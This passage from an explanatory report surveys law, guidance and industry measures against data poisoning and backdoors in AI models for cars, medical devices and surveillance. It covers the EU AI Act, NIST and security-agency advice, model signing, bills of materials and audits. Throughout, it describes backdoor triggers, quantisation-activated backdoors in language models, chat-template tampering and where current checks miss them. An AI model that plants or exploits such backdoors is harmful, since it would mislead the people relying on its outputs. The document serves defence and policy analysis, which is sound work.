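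The Act requires the maker to describe its data sources, labelling, tests and security measures in technical documentation, which national authorities can demand. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the maker must also detect poisoning where appropriate, an assessor might ask for a backdoor scan, but the Act doesn't specify a method or a detection rate.

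### Which systems, and from when?

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as biometric identification, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first deadline by 16 months and the second by 12. The table shows how this affects the systems covered so far.

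| System | When Articles 10 and 15 apply | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition that searches a crowd for people on a list | 2 December 2027 | An outside body, or the maker if it follows approved standards |
| Emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 | The maker, unless the system is also a medical device |
| Diagnostic model that needs outside approval as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | The body that assesses the device |
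| Driving software in a car | Not directly | The vehicle approval authority, under vehicle law |
| Face lock that only confirms a claimed identity | Not as biometric identification | Nobody, under this part of the Act |

Cars are exempt from almost everything in the Act, including Articles 10 and 15, because the final text leaves vehicle law in Section B of Annex I. All products in that section have the same exemption. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but the Omnibus says only that product laws in Section B will incorporate them "in due course". It sets a deadline of August 2028 for machinery, which it moved into the same section. Medical devices stay in Section A, where the high-risk requirements apply directly.

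Older systems can remain exempt for much longer. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Retraining can introduce new poisoned data, but it isn't clear whether retraining an otherwise unchanged network on new scans counts as a significant change of design.

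Many makers build on somebody else's model. Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a component to agree in writing with the maker what information and technical access it will provide. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A device maker that downloads a specialised open-source X-ray model therefore can't use this rule to obtain the model's training records, but remains responsible for the finished device.

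Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them and carry out adversarial testing. A medical AI assistant built on such a model may benefit from these measures, but the testing does not have to include a search for backdoors.

### NIST's taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary and states that it has no legal force. It deliberately leaves open how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on how the system is used. It sets no test for makers to pass, and nobody checks whether they follow it.

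It is most useful for its frank account of what the defences can do. Vassilev and colleagues point out that most defences have worked in experiments but come with no guarantee, and that users may be unable to audit a model's weights as they would open-source software. They suggest combining several defences, such as filtering the data, training methods that tolerate some poisoned data, and cryptographic proof of where data and models came from. Organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings may need safeguards beyond adversarial testing.

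One of their warnings is that attackers can prepare a language model that looks harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after the user quantises it to save memory. A company that installs a quantised model on a small device should therefore test that version, even if the original has passed.

### Advice from the security agencies

The most specific advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The advice isn't binding. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encourages federal bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

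The guidance recommends storing training data in a signed database that only accepts additions. If a curator crops or relabels an image, the new version becomes a separate entry, signed by the curator. The software checks the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits everything. This would make a poisoned model easier to repair, because the developer could go back to the earlier entries.

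The table compares some of the agencies' recommendations with the attacks described earlier. The last two columns are an assessment based on those experiments, not part of the guidance.

| Recommendation | Attack it could stop | Attack it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check each file's hash on download | Somebody buys an expired domain and replaces the images | Somebody poisons the images before the curator makes the hashes |
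| Have people sign their changes | An intruder edits stored data | An authorised annotator signs a false label |
| Accept a web image and caption only if many sites carry the pair | Somebody controls one site | Somebody plants the pair on many sites |
| Remove statistical outliers | Crude poison that looks unlike other data | Clean-label poison that resembles ordinary examples |
| Combine several distinct models | Poison reaches only a few of the models | All the models learned from the same poisoned source |
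| Add more clean data | General corruption | A backdoor with a rare trigger |

In the last recommendation, NSA and its partners say that extra data can "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that they lose their effect on the model. Souly and colleagues' later results suggest that this doesn't work against a simple backdoor, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can even strengthen one. A developer who follows this advice may pay for a lot of data without weakening the backdoor.

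The guidance also overstates how easy it is to tell an attack from data drift, the gradual change in the inputs a system receives. It suggests that slow changes in performance probably indicate drift and abrupt, dramatic ones an attack. But a good backdoor causes no visible change on ordinary inputs, and a malicious hospital in a federated system could introduce its changes gradually over many rounds of training. Monitoring is still worthwhile, but a slow decline doesn't rule out an attack.

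The agencies want suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no *known* compromised data, so the certification doesn't cover poison that nobody has found. Suppose that one dataset in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and that the suppliers' checks find 60% of these. About one in 2,500 of the certified datasets would still be poisoned. For a product that drew on ten datasets, certification would reduce the chance of including at least one poisoned dataset, but only from about 1% to roughly 0.4%.

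The NSA and its partners say that organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data properly shouldn't use it until there are better ways to establish trust in it.

### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. It calls for developers to document where they got public training data and how they used it, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It also calls for them to publish hashes of the model components they share. Buyers can request these records, but no regulator enforces the code.

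The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned this work into a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which it published in December. The standard builds on the code and on earlier guidelines from the UK and US cyber agencies, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK. When ETSI (2026) announced the standard the following month, it named data poisoning among the risks.

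Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers, but only if the Commission has listed it for that purpose. EVS, Estonia's standards body, lists no directive or regulation for the European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which suggests that following it brings no such presumption. The standard isn't law, but a hospital could still make it a condition of a contract, and the supplier would then have to comply.

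### Vehicles

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on car cybersecurity. It applies in countries that have adopted it, and since July 2024 it has covered all new cars sold in the EU. The manufacturer must show an approval authority that it has a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. It must then assess the risks to each type of vehicle and test the protections. The system's certificate lasts up to three years, and the manufacturer must report on its monitoring at least once a year.

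An annex lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, including tampering with software and updates, but it doesn't name poisoned training data. The manufacturer must also show how it manages risks from suppliers, so an authority could ask how it checks photographs labelled by an outside firm, such as the one Han and colleagues imagined. An authority would probably ask only if its inspectors knew about the problem.

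UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates from tampering, record which version each type of vehicle runs, and confirm that an update is safe before sending it out. These measures are a strong defence against someone replacing a model file on its way to the cars, but they do nothing about a backdoor that was already in the model when the manufacturer approved it.

Rules specific to automated driving focus more on overall safety. The EU has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. UN negotiators prepared a wider regulation for a vote in June 2026. Their draft would require the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. An authority would audit it. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation scheme, but much of it still needs further regulations to take effect.

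Road tests under such rules would probably not reveal a backdoor. If the arrangement of cones that triggers it occurs in one road scene in 100,000, an assessor who tests 1,000 random scenes has about a 1% chance of including it. The Omnibus lets EU countries allow road trials that check automated vehicles against the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on data and cybersecurity. A country that allows these trials could ask for training records as well as driving results, but no country has to.

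The United States doesn't approve new types of car before sale. Manufacturers certify that they meet federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity, and the road safety regulator's advice on the subject is voluntary. Starting with model year 2027, however, a Commerce Department rule bans connected cars whose automated-driving or communications software comes from companies with certain links to China or Russia. Manufacturers have to declare that they comply.

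The ban could keep out a supplier that a hostile state has ordered to plant a backdoor. But it is based on who made the software, so it would not block an American supplier that trained its model on a poisoned public dataset.

China's mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity has applied to new types of car since January 2026. It requires a management system and specifies technical tests of a car's external connections, communications, updates and stored data. These tests could expose a way for an intruder to reach the model, but they don't check how the model responds to a trigger.

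### Medical devices

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale. It must also show that its processes provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. The FDA reviews this material before the device goes on sale and can refuse an application that lacks it.

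The list of software components helps a hospital find out whether a device contains a program with a newly discovered flaw. It is much less useful against poisoning, because a model trained on poisoned scans has the same components as one trained on clean scans. Section 524B doesn't mention training data or require a backdoor test, although the FDA could treat a known risk of poisoning as part of the device's overall security.

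The agency's draft guidance on AI, issued in January 2025, names data poisoning as a threat to AI-enabled devices. It recommends that makers describe how they collected and labelled their data, test on data independent of the training set, and report results for different groups of patients. Independent test data would keep poisoned images from ending up in both the training and test sets, and results by group could reveal an attack aimed at one group. Neither would reveal an artificial trigger that the test data doesn't contain. The draft creates no duties, and a final version would also only make recommendations.

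EU medical device law requires makers to develop software to the state of the art, including in information security, and to protect it from unauthorised access. A notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to assess products, checks most software used for diagnosis. From August 2028, the same assessment will also cover the AI Act's requirements on data and poisoning. Under the Omnibus, notified bodies that already assess devices can do this work if their competence has been checked, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

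Parts of this could still change. The Omnibus requires the Commission to decide by August 2027 which AI Act duties device makers can skip because device law already gives equal protection. General rules on information security shouldn't automatically count as equal to a duty that specifically covers poisoning. Separately, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify device law and amend the list in Annex I. If a later law moved medical devices into Section B, Articles 10 and 15 would stop applying to them directly, as with cars.

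A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients may be exempt from much of this, even though such models are the most exposed to attack by the hospital's own insiders. On certain conditions, EU device law exempts in-house devices from most requirements, including assessment by an outside "notified body". The AI Act classes a medical device as high-risk only if it needs outside assessment, so on a plain reading many in-house models would not count as high-risk either.

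The Omnibus gives hospitals some help with detection. It added Article 4a, which lets users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find biases that could affect people's health. An attack on one group of patients would look like a bias at first, so a search for bias might find it. This weakens Abtahi's argument that privacy law protects attackers, at least within one hospital. But the article forbids giving other parties access to the data, so hospitals couldn't rely on it to pool their records and trace a poisoned federated model.

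### Biometric surveillance

The AI Act bans some kinds of surveillance, even by systems that nobody has poisoned. Since February 2025, police have been allowed to use live face recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. The Act also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet or security cameras. If companies obey, this ban gives people in the EU some of the protection they might otherwise seek from cloaking tools such as Fawkes.

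The high-risk duties will apply to permitted systems for identifying people at a distance from December 2027. A maker that hasn't fully applied harmonised standards needs an outside assessment. If the system is intended for the police or immigration authorities, the national market surveillance authority does the assessment. Unlike a private assessor, the authority doesn't depend on the maker for business, but it may have little experience of poisoned models.

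The Act will also require two trained people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They should catch many of the false matches that a pair of sunglasses could cause, but they can't catch a match that the system misses. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police and border control where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

These biometric rules don't cover all surveillance software. The person detectors that Ma and colleagues fooled with a T-shirt, for example, find people without identifying them, so they aren't biometric identification systems. They could still count as high-risk for other reasons, such as being a safety component of critical infrastructure.

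Makers of networked cameras and face-recognition software may have another way to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on connected products, has its own security requirements, most of which start to apply in December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets them is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too, as far as its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover cars or medical devices, so their makers can't use this route. For products that do use it, an assessor used to checking passwords and updates might overlook training data. The AI Act's introductory text says that the risk assessment should consider data poisoning, but that text guides interpretation and doesn't create a legal duty.

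Other governments restrict suppliers. Since 2019, US law has barred federal agencies from buying video surveillance equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and several other Chinese companies, and it later barred agencies from contracting with businesses that use it. In 2022 the UK government told its departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the cameras came from companies subject to China's intelligence law. Buyers can apply such rules by checking a brand name, which is far easier than inspecting a model. The rules reduce the risk of a restricted manufacturer planting a backdoor, but other manufacturers' models could still contain one.

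NIST also tests face-recognition software that companies voluntarily submit, using large collections of photographs to measure how often a program fails to recognize someone or mistakes one person for another. A good score does not show that the program has no backdoor.

### Are the rules too vague?

Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in Article 15 and in the rules for general-purpose models. They argue that the Act's legal terms don't match those of machine-learning research well, which makes the requirements hard to apply. For poisoning, for example, Article 15 requires a maker to take measures "where appropriate", but it doesn't specify how many poisoned images a model should withstand or how often a scanner should detect a backdoor.

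The EU expects technical standards to supply the detail, and under the Act the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. But the standards are late, which the Omnibus cites as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. It also calls for the Commission to have supporting guidance ready in time.

The NSA and its partner security agencies say it is impractical for now to prescribe exact methods for filtering poisoned data, and call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". Results from TrojAI support this view. Detectors transferred poorly between images and text, so a law that set one detection rate for every kind of model would mean little. A manufacturer could also meet the requirement by choosing a test that suited its detector.

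That defence is much weaker for record-keeping. The agencies' guidance already explains how to hash files, sign changes and keep old versions of data. A regulator could require these steps for diagnostic scans or police face databases without waiting for a better detector, and an inspector could check whether a company had followed them. Such a rule would make an attack easier to trace and a model easier to repair, though it wouldn't prove that the data was clean.

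### Are they too expensive?

Companies also complain about cost, especially those that already follow detailed product laws. The Omnibus largely accepts this complaint, saying that late standards and unprepared national authorities made the burden heavier than expected. It also says the burden can be eased without reducing protection. Device makers can include the AI Act's risk and quality checks in the ones they already do, and the Commission must publish guidelines on this by August 2027. Smaller companies can file simpler documentation and face lower maximum fines.

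The EU has a stronger reply to the charge that the AI Act duplicates product laws. According to the Omnibus, the Act covers risks specific to AI, including attacks by third parties, that those laws don't address. Poisoning fits that description, because a device maker can write secure software, keep intruders out of its network and still train on falsely labelled scans.

The concessions to small companies are harder to justify on security grounds, because a small vendor's model may run in as many hospitals as a large one's. The Omnibus partly addresses this, since it lets smaller companies use a simpler quality system but still requires them to meet the Act's standards of rigour and protection. Simpler paperwork should be harmless if it still records where the data came from.

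Carlini and colleagues found that strict hash checks on an old web dataset reject many images that are probably harmless. A hospital that stores its own scans and hashes them on arrival would avoid this loss, so a rule requiring these checks would be much less of a burden for the hospital than for a company that trains on web data.

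## What has industry proposed, and what does it prove?

Companies and standards bodies have proposed digital signatures for models, lists of the data and components behind them, records of how developers built them, and engineering standards for the products that use them. These measures can show where a model came from and whether anyone has since changed it, but not that its training data was free of poison. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its catalogue, but several of the other measures are still proposals or trials.

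*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes three kinds of claims that a model's maker can sign. The maker can claim that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, or that it has some property, such as a score on a test. Each signature proves who made the claim, but the user still has to decide whether to believe it.

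### Signing a model

Google's (2025) basic reason for signing models is that nobody can tell by looking at a model's weights whether someone has tampered with them. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a program for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature format that followed in June.

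1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and the settings. Changing even one bit of a file gives a different hash.
2. The software puts the hashes in a list and signs the whole list with a private key that only the publisher holds.
3. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the downloaded files again, and compares the results with the list. If any hash differs, the check fails.

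NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* demonstrates signing on a model called DashCamNet. If an attacker replaced that model on a download server with a copy that ignores stop signs marked with a yellow square, the copy's hash would differ from the one on NVIDIA's signed list. The attacker couldn't sign a new list without NVIDIA's private key.

If somebody had instead poisoned the training data months earlier, training would have produced the poisoned weights w*(P), and the publisher would have hashed and signed those. Every customer who checked the file would find that it matched. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness.

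The protection also depends on when the publisher signs the model. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so an employee could edit the weights between training and signing, as Zehavi and colleagues edited weights to hide a face, and the altered model would still get a valid signature. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature each time somebody uses the model.

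Some publishers sign only part of what they release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that the unsigned part often includes templates and settings files, which attackers can change without invalidating the signature. Pillar Security and Fujitsu's attack used a chat template of this kind. Signing the whole release would make any later change to the template detectable.

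Finally, users have to check who signed the model. The publisher of the fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face could have signed it validly under the name "Open-OSS". Only users who insisted on OpenAI's own signature would have been safe.

### Who signs, and who checks?

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the catalogue since March 2025. That July, Google's model-sharing site Kaggle was still at the prototype stage. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the prototype, in which the site automatically signs each upload with the uploader's identity and records the event in a public log. This would make signing almost effortless, but an attacker who stole a model maker's login could have the site sign a tampered model in the maker's name. IBM also offers signatures for its Granite models, partly to get feedback from users.

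A model's signature protects only people who check it. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but customers have to check the signature themselves in a separate step. It is unclear how many do.

### Compressed copies

Many people who run a language model on their own computer download a quantised copy, usually made by someone other than the model's developer. The developer's signature covers the original weights, not the copy. The person who made the copy can sign it too, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest person can just as validly sign a backdoored copy.

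A user could settle the matter by repeating the compression and comparing the two files. To do that, they need to know exactly how the original was compressed, including the software settings, because computers round numbers in different ways. Suppose a program keeps three digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product first, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Such differences can change the compressed file even when nobody has tampered with it.

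Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, and excluded two that contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded all the settings needed to reproduce its files, although 148 made the source files available. Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories. They couldn't reproduce any file in a widely used 4-bit format from the published information alone. After working out the missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight test files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

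File differences between machines look fairly easy to fix. One compiler setting produced identical files on every machine tested and raised the model's perplexity by only 0.06%. A user could instead accept files that differ slightly, but Liu and Tsai found that a carefully targeted edit could pass that looser check.

Even an exact match shows only that the compression was done as claimed. If the original weights contained a backdoor, or an attacker had designed them to become harmful once compressed, the user would reproduce the same harmful file.

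### Files that can't carry code

Some model file formats can hide malicious code, including Python's pickle, which many older model files use. The newer safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of their layout. It is already widely used, and a company can refuse to load anything else.

This would have stopped the models that ReversingLabs found, which took over a computer as it loaded them. It wouldn't have stopped the fake OpenAI release, because the instructions on that page were to run a separate script. It also wouldn't affect a backdoor in the weights, so the BadNets stop-sign model would behave the same way in either format.

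### Lists of data and components

Software companies have long published bills of materials, which list the programs inside a product. The two main standards for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now also cover AI. An example from CycloneDX describes a speech model and links it to its training data and the earlier model it was based on. SPDX's *Dataset* profile covers how a dataset was prepared, its characteristics and how to get it. A record must give the dataset's licence to conform to the profile.

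In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary minimum for such lists. It includes ten entries for each dataset, including a hash and an account of where the data came from and how it was collected, processed and labelled. The group warns that a list alone isn't enough to secure a supply chain.

A list is the maker's own description, so it proves little unless somebody checks it. It is mainly useful after poisoned data has been discovered. If investigators find poison in a public X-ray collection, a vendor with accurate lists can quickly identify every product that used the collection.

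An entry for LAION-400M needs a hash of the downloaded copy to establish which images the developer trained on, because the images at some of the dataset's addresses may have changed since it came out. But if the developer made the hash after the images were poisoned, it identifies the poisoned copy.

A standard called C2PA also lets a camera attach a signed record to each photograph. If a labelling firm pasted traffic cones into a signed photograph, the signature would become invalid. However, the signature wouldn't cover a lane boundary that the firm drew later in a separate file, and a photograph of real cones that somebody had put on the road would still have a valid signature.

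In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, using whatever information the models' publishers had made public. Only 38,542 lists, or 39%, named a dataset. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and about 20 of those points came from basic fields, such as a serial number, that every list had. Medical and car companies may keep better records privately, but a company that builds on one of these public models often couldn't find out what data the model was trained on.

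SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) described adoption as slow and many existing lists as incomplete or inaccurate. Commercial tools have since appeared. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a product that fills in part of the list automatically and exports it in either format. Customers can edit some fields, so an auditor would still need to compare those fields with the original records.

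### Build records

Google (2023) proposed extending SLSA, a framework for recording how software is built, to AI models. The system that runs the training would write the record, so an engineer couldn't easily falsify it. The record would contain hashes of the training code, the data, any starting model and the finished weights.

If somebody edited the weights after training, the weights would no longer match the record. If somebody swapped the dataset after the company approved it, the record would contain the wrong hash. But if the approved dataset was already poisoned, the record would be accurate and give no warning.

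A dishonest training provider, like the one in BadNets, could also falsify the record, because it controls the logging system. A customer could try to check the record by repeating the training, but large training runs rarely produce exactly the same weights twice. Some processors can sign a statement of which program ran on which data. Erfan and colleagues cite several research systems that use such hardware to document training.

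Much of this was still only planned in 2025. The signing project launched without support for separate dataset signatures, and in June its developers still listed training-data sources among the information they hoped to add.

### Standards for cars

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the main engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, and carmakers commonly use it to help meet UN Regulation 155. It requires them to analyse threats throughout a vehicle's life and to agree security responsibilities with suppliers. It has no specific requirements for training data, so a carmaker will analyse the threat of a dishonest labelling firm only if its own staff think to include it.

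ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI safety in road vehicles and pays much more attention to data. It expects developers to specify what a dataset must contain, check that it does, and maintain it as conditions change. However, it is mainly concerned with errors and weaknesses, not deliberate attacks. The attack by Han and colleagues needed only 20 altered photographs in a set of 3,626, and a set like that could still contain the specified mixture of bends, weather and traffic.

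Checking labels would work better against this attack if the developer hired a second firm. Suppose the second firm labels a random 5% of the photographs again, without seeing the first firm's work. If it always notices a wrong lane boundary, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Relabelling 10% would raise this to 88%, but it wouldn't catch Han and colleagues' hidden version, in which the labels look right until software shrinks the pictures.

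UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case that an independent assessor reviews. The developer has to justify its use of machine learning, including the training data. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for this, so the result depends heavily on which objections the assessor raises.

A safety case may rely on a lane detector's low error rate in thousands of test scenes, but that rate means little if an attacker has poisoned the training data and can place traffic cones to trigger an error. The developer could respond with a narrower claim, such as that no single data supplier can change how the car follows its lane. To test this, the developer could retrain the detector several times, leaving out one supplier's data each time, and look for scenes where the results differ sharply. This would be expensive for a large model, but it would address the attack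 more directly than another million miles of ordinary driving.

### Health-sector schemes

The Coalition for Health AI, a US group that includes hospitals and technology companies, has published a standard model card for medical AI. Vendors use it to describe a model's purpose, training data, known risks and test results. A children's hospital could learn from the card that a vendor had trained its model only on adults.

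The scheme is voluntary, and the vendor fills in the card itself. An honest vendor that doesn't know its data is poisoned will complete every field correctly, and the card will give the hospital no reason for concern. The hospital could also ask, for example, who labelled the scans and whether anyone compared the labels with the original reports.

### What an auditor needs to see

In adversarial testing, people try to make a model fail, for example by putting cones beside a test track or wearing unusual glasses in front of a camera. Any failure they find is a real problem, but if the model passes, they have ruled out only the triggers they tried.

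An outside auditor can do much more with access to the company's files. Each row of the table adds to the access in the row above.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to send inputs | Accuracy, and any triggers the auditor thinks of | Other triggers |
| The weights | Differences from a trusted original, and backdoors that a scanner can find | Subtler backdoors |
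| The training data and labelling records | Labels that conflict with the originals, and who wrote them | Poison with correct-looking labels |
| The training code and enough computing power | Whether a suspicious behaviour disappears without one supplier's data | Behaviour that nobody has noticed |

Companies have reasons to refuse the last two, since the data may include patients' records or trade secrets. To protect them, the auditor could work on the company's own computers and take away only the results. But an audit can't find much if the company only lets the auditor send questions through a web page.

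The auditor also has to make sure that customers receive the model that was audited. Signing helps because the auditor can include the model's hash in a signed report. If the company later retrains the model, the hash changes, and customers can see that the audit no longer covers it.

### One model from archive to clinic

*Sentry* (2025) argues that developers need to verify data and models at every step, because attackers can target any of them. For example, a company might collect chest X-rays from several hospitals, train a pneumonia detector on them and sell it to a clinic. The table shows one possible attack at each step.

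| Step | Attack | What would catch it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital stores a scan | A technician adds a trigger before the system hashes the image | Possibly a radiologist who looks at the scan | The hash and every later signature |
| A firm labels a copy | An annotator labels pneumonia as normal | Comparison with the radiologist's report | The annotator's own signature |
| The company stores the approved data | An intruder replaces 250 images | A hash check just before training | A component list without hashes |
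| The company downloads a starting model | The model's maker has planted a backdoor | Possibly a backdoor scan | The maker's signature and a code-free format |
| The company trains the detector | An engineer edits the weights afterwards | Comparison with the hash in the build record | A signature made at publication |
| The company compresses the detector | Somebody alters the compressed file | Repeating the compression with the same settings | A signature on the uncompressed version |
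| The clinic downloads the detector | An attacker swaps the file | The company's signature, if the clinic checks it | A component list |
| The clinic runs the detector | Another program flips a bit in memory | Usually error-correcting memory | A signature check on the stored file |

Most of the checks in the lower half of the table take seconds or minutes, because software can do them by comparing hashes. The first two attacks are harder to catch because someone has to judge whether a picture or a label is right. A carmaker faces a similar sequence, with road footage in place of scans and a software update in place of the download.

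The records also help if the attack succeeds. Suppose the clinic notices a year later that the detector keeps missing pneumonia in X-rays with an odd mark in one corner, and the company traces the mark to one hospital's scans. The build records would identify every version trained on those scans, and the component lists would identify the products that contain those versions. The company could then warn the affected clinics and, if it had kept the rest of the data, retrain without that hospital's scans.
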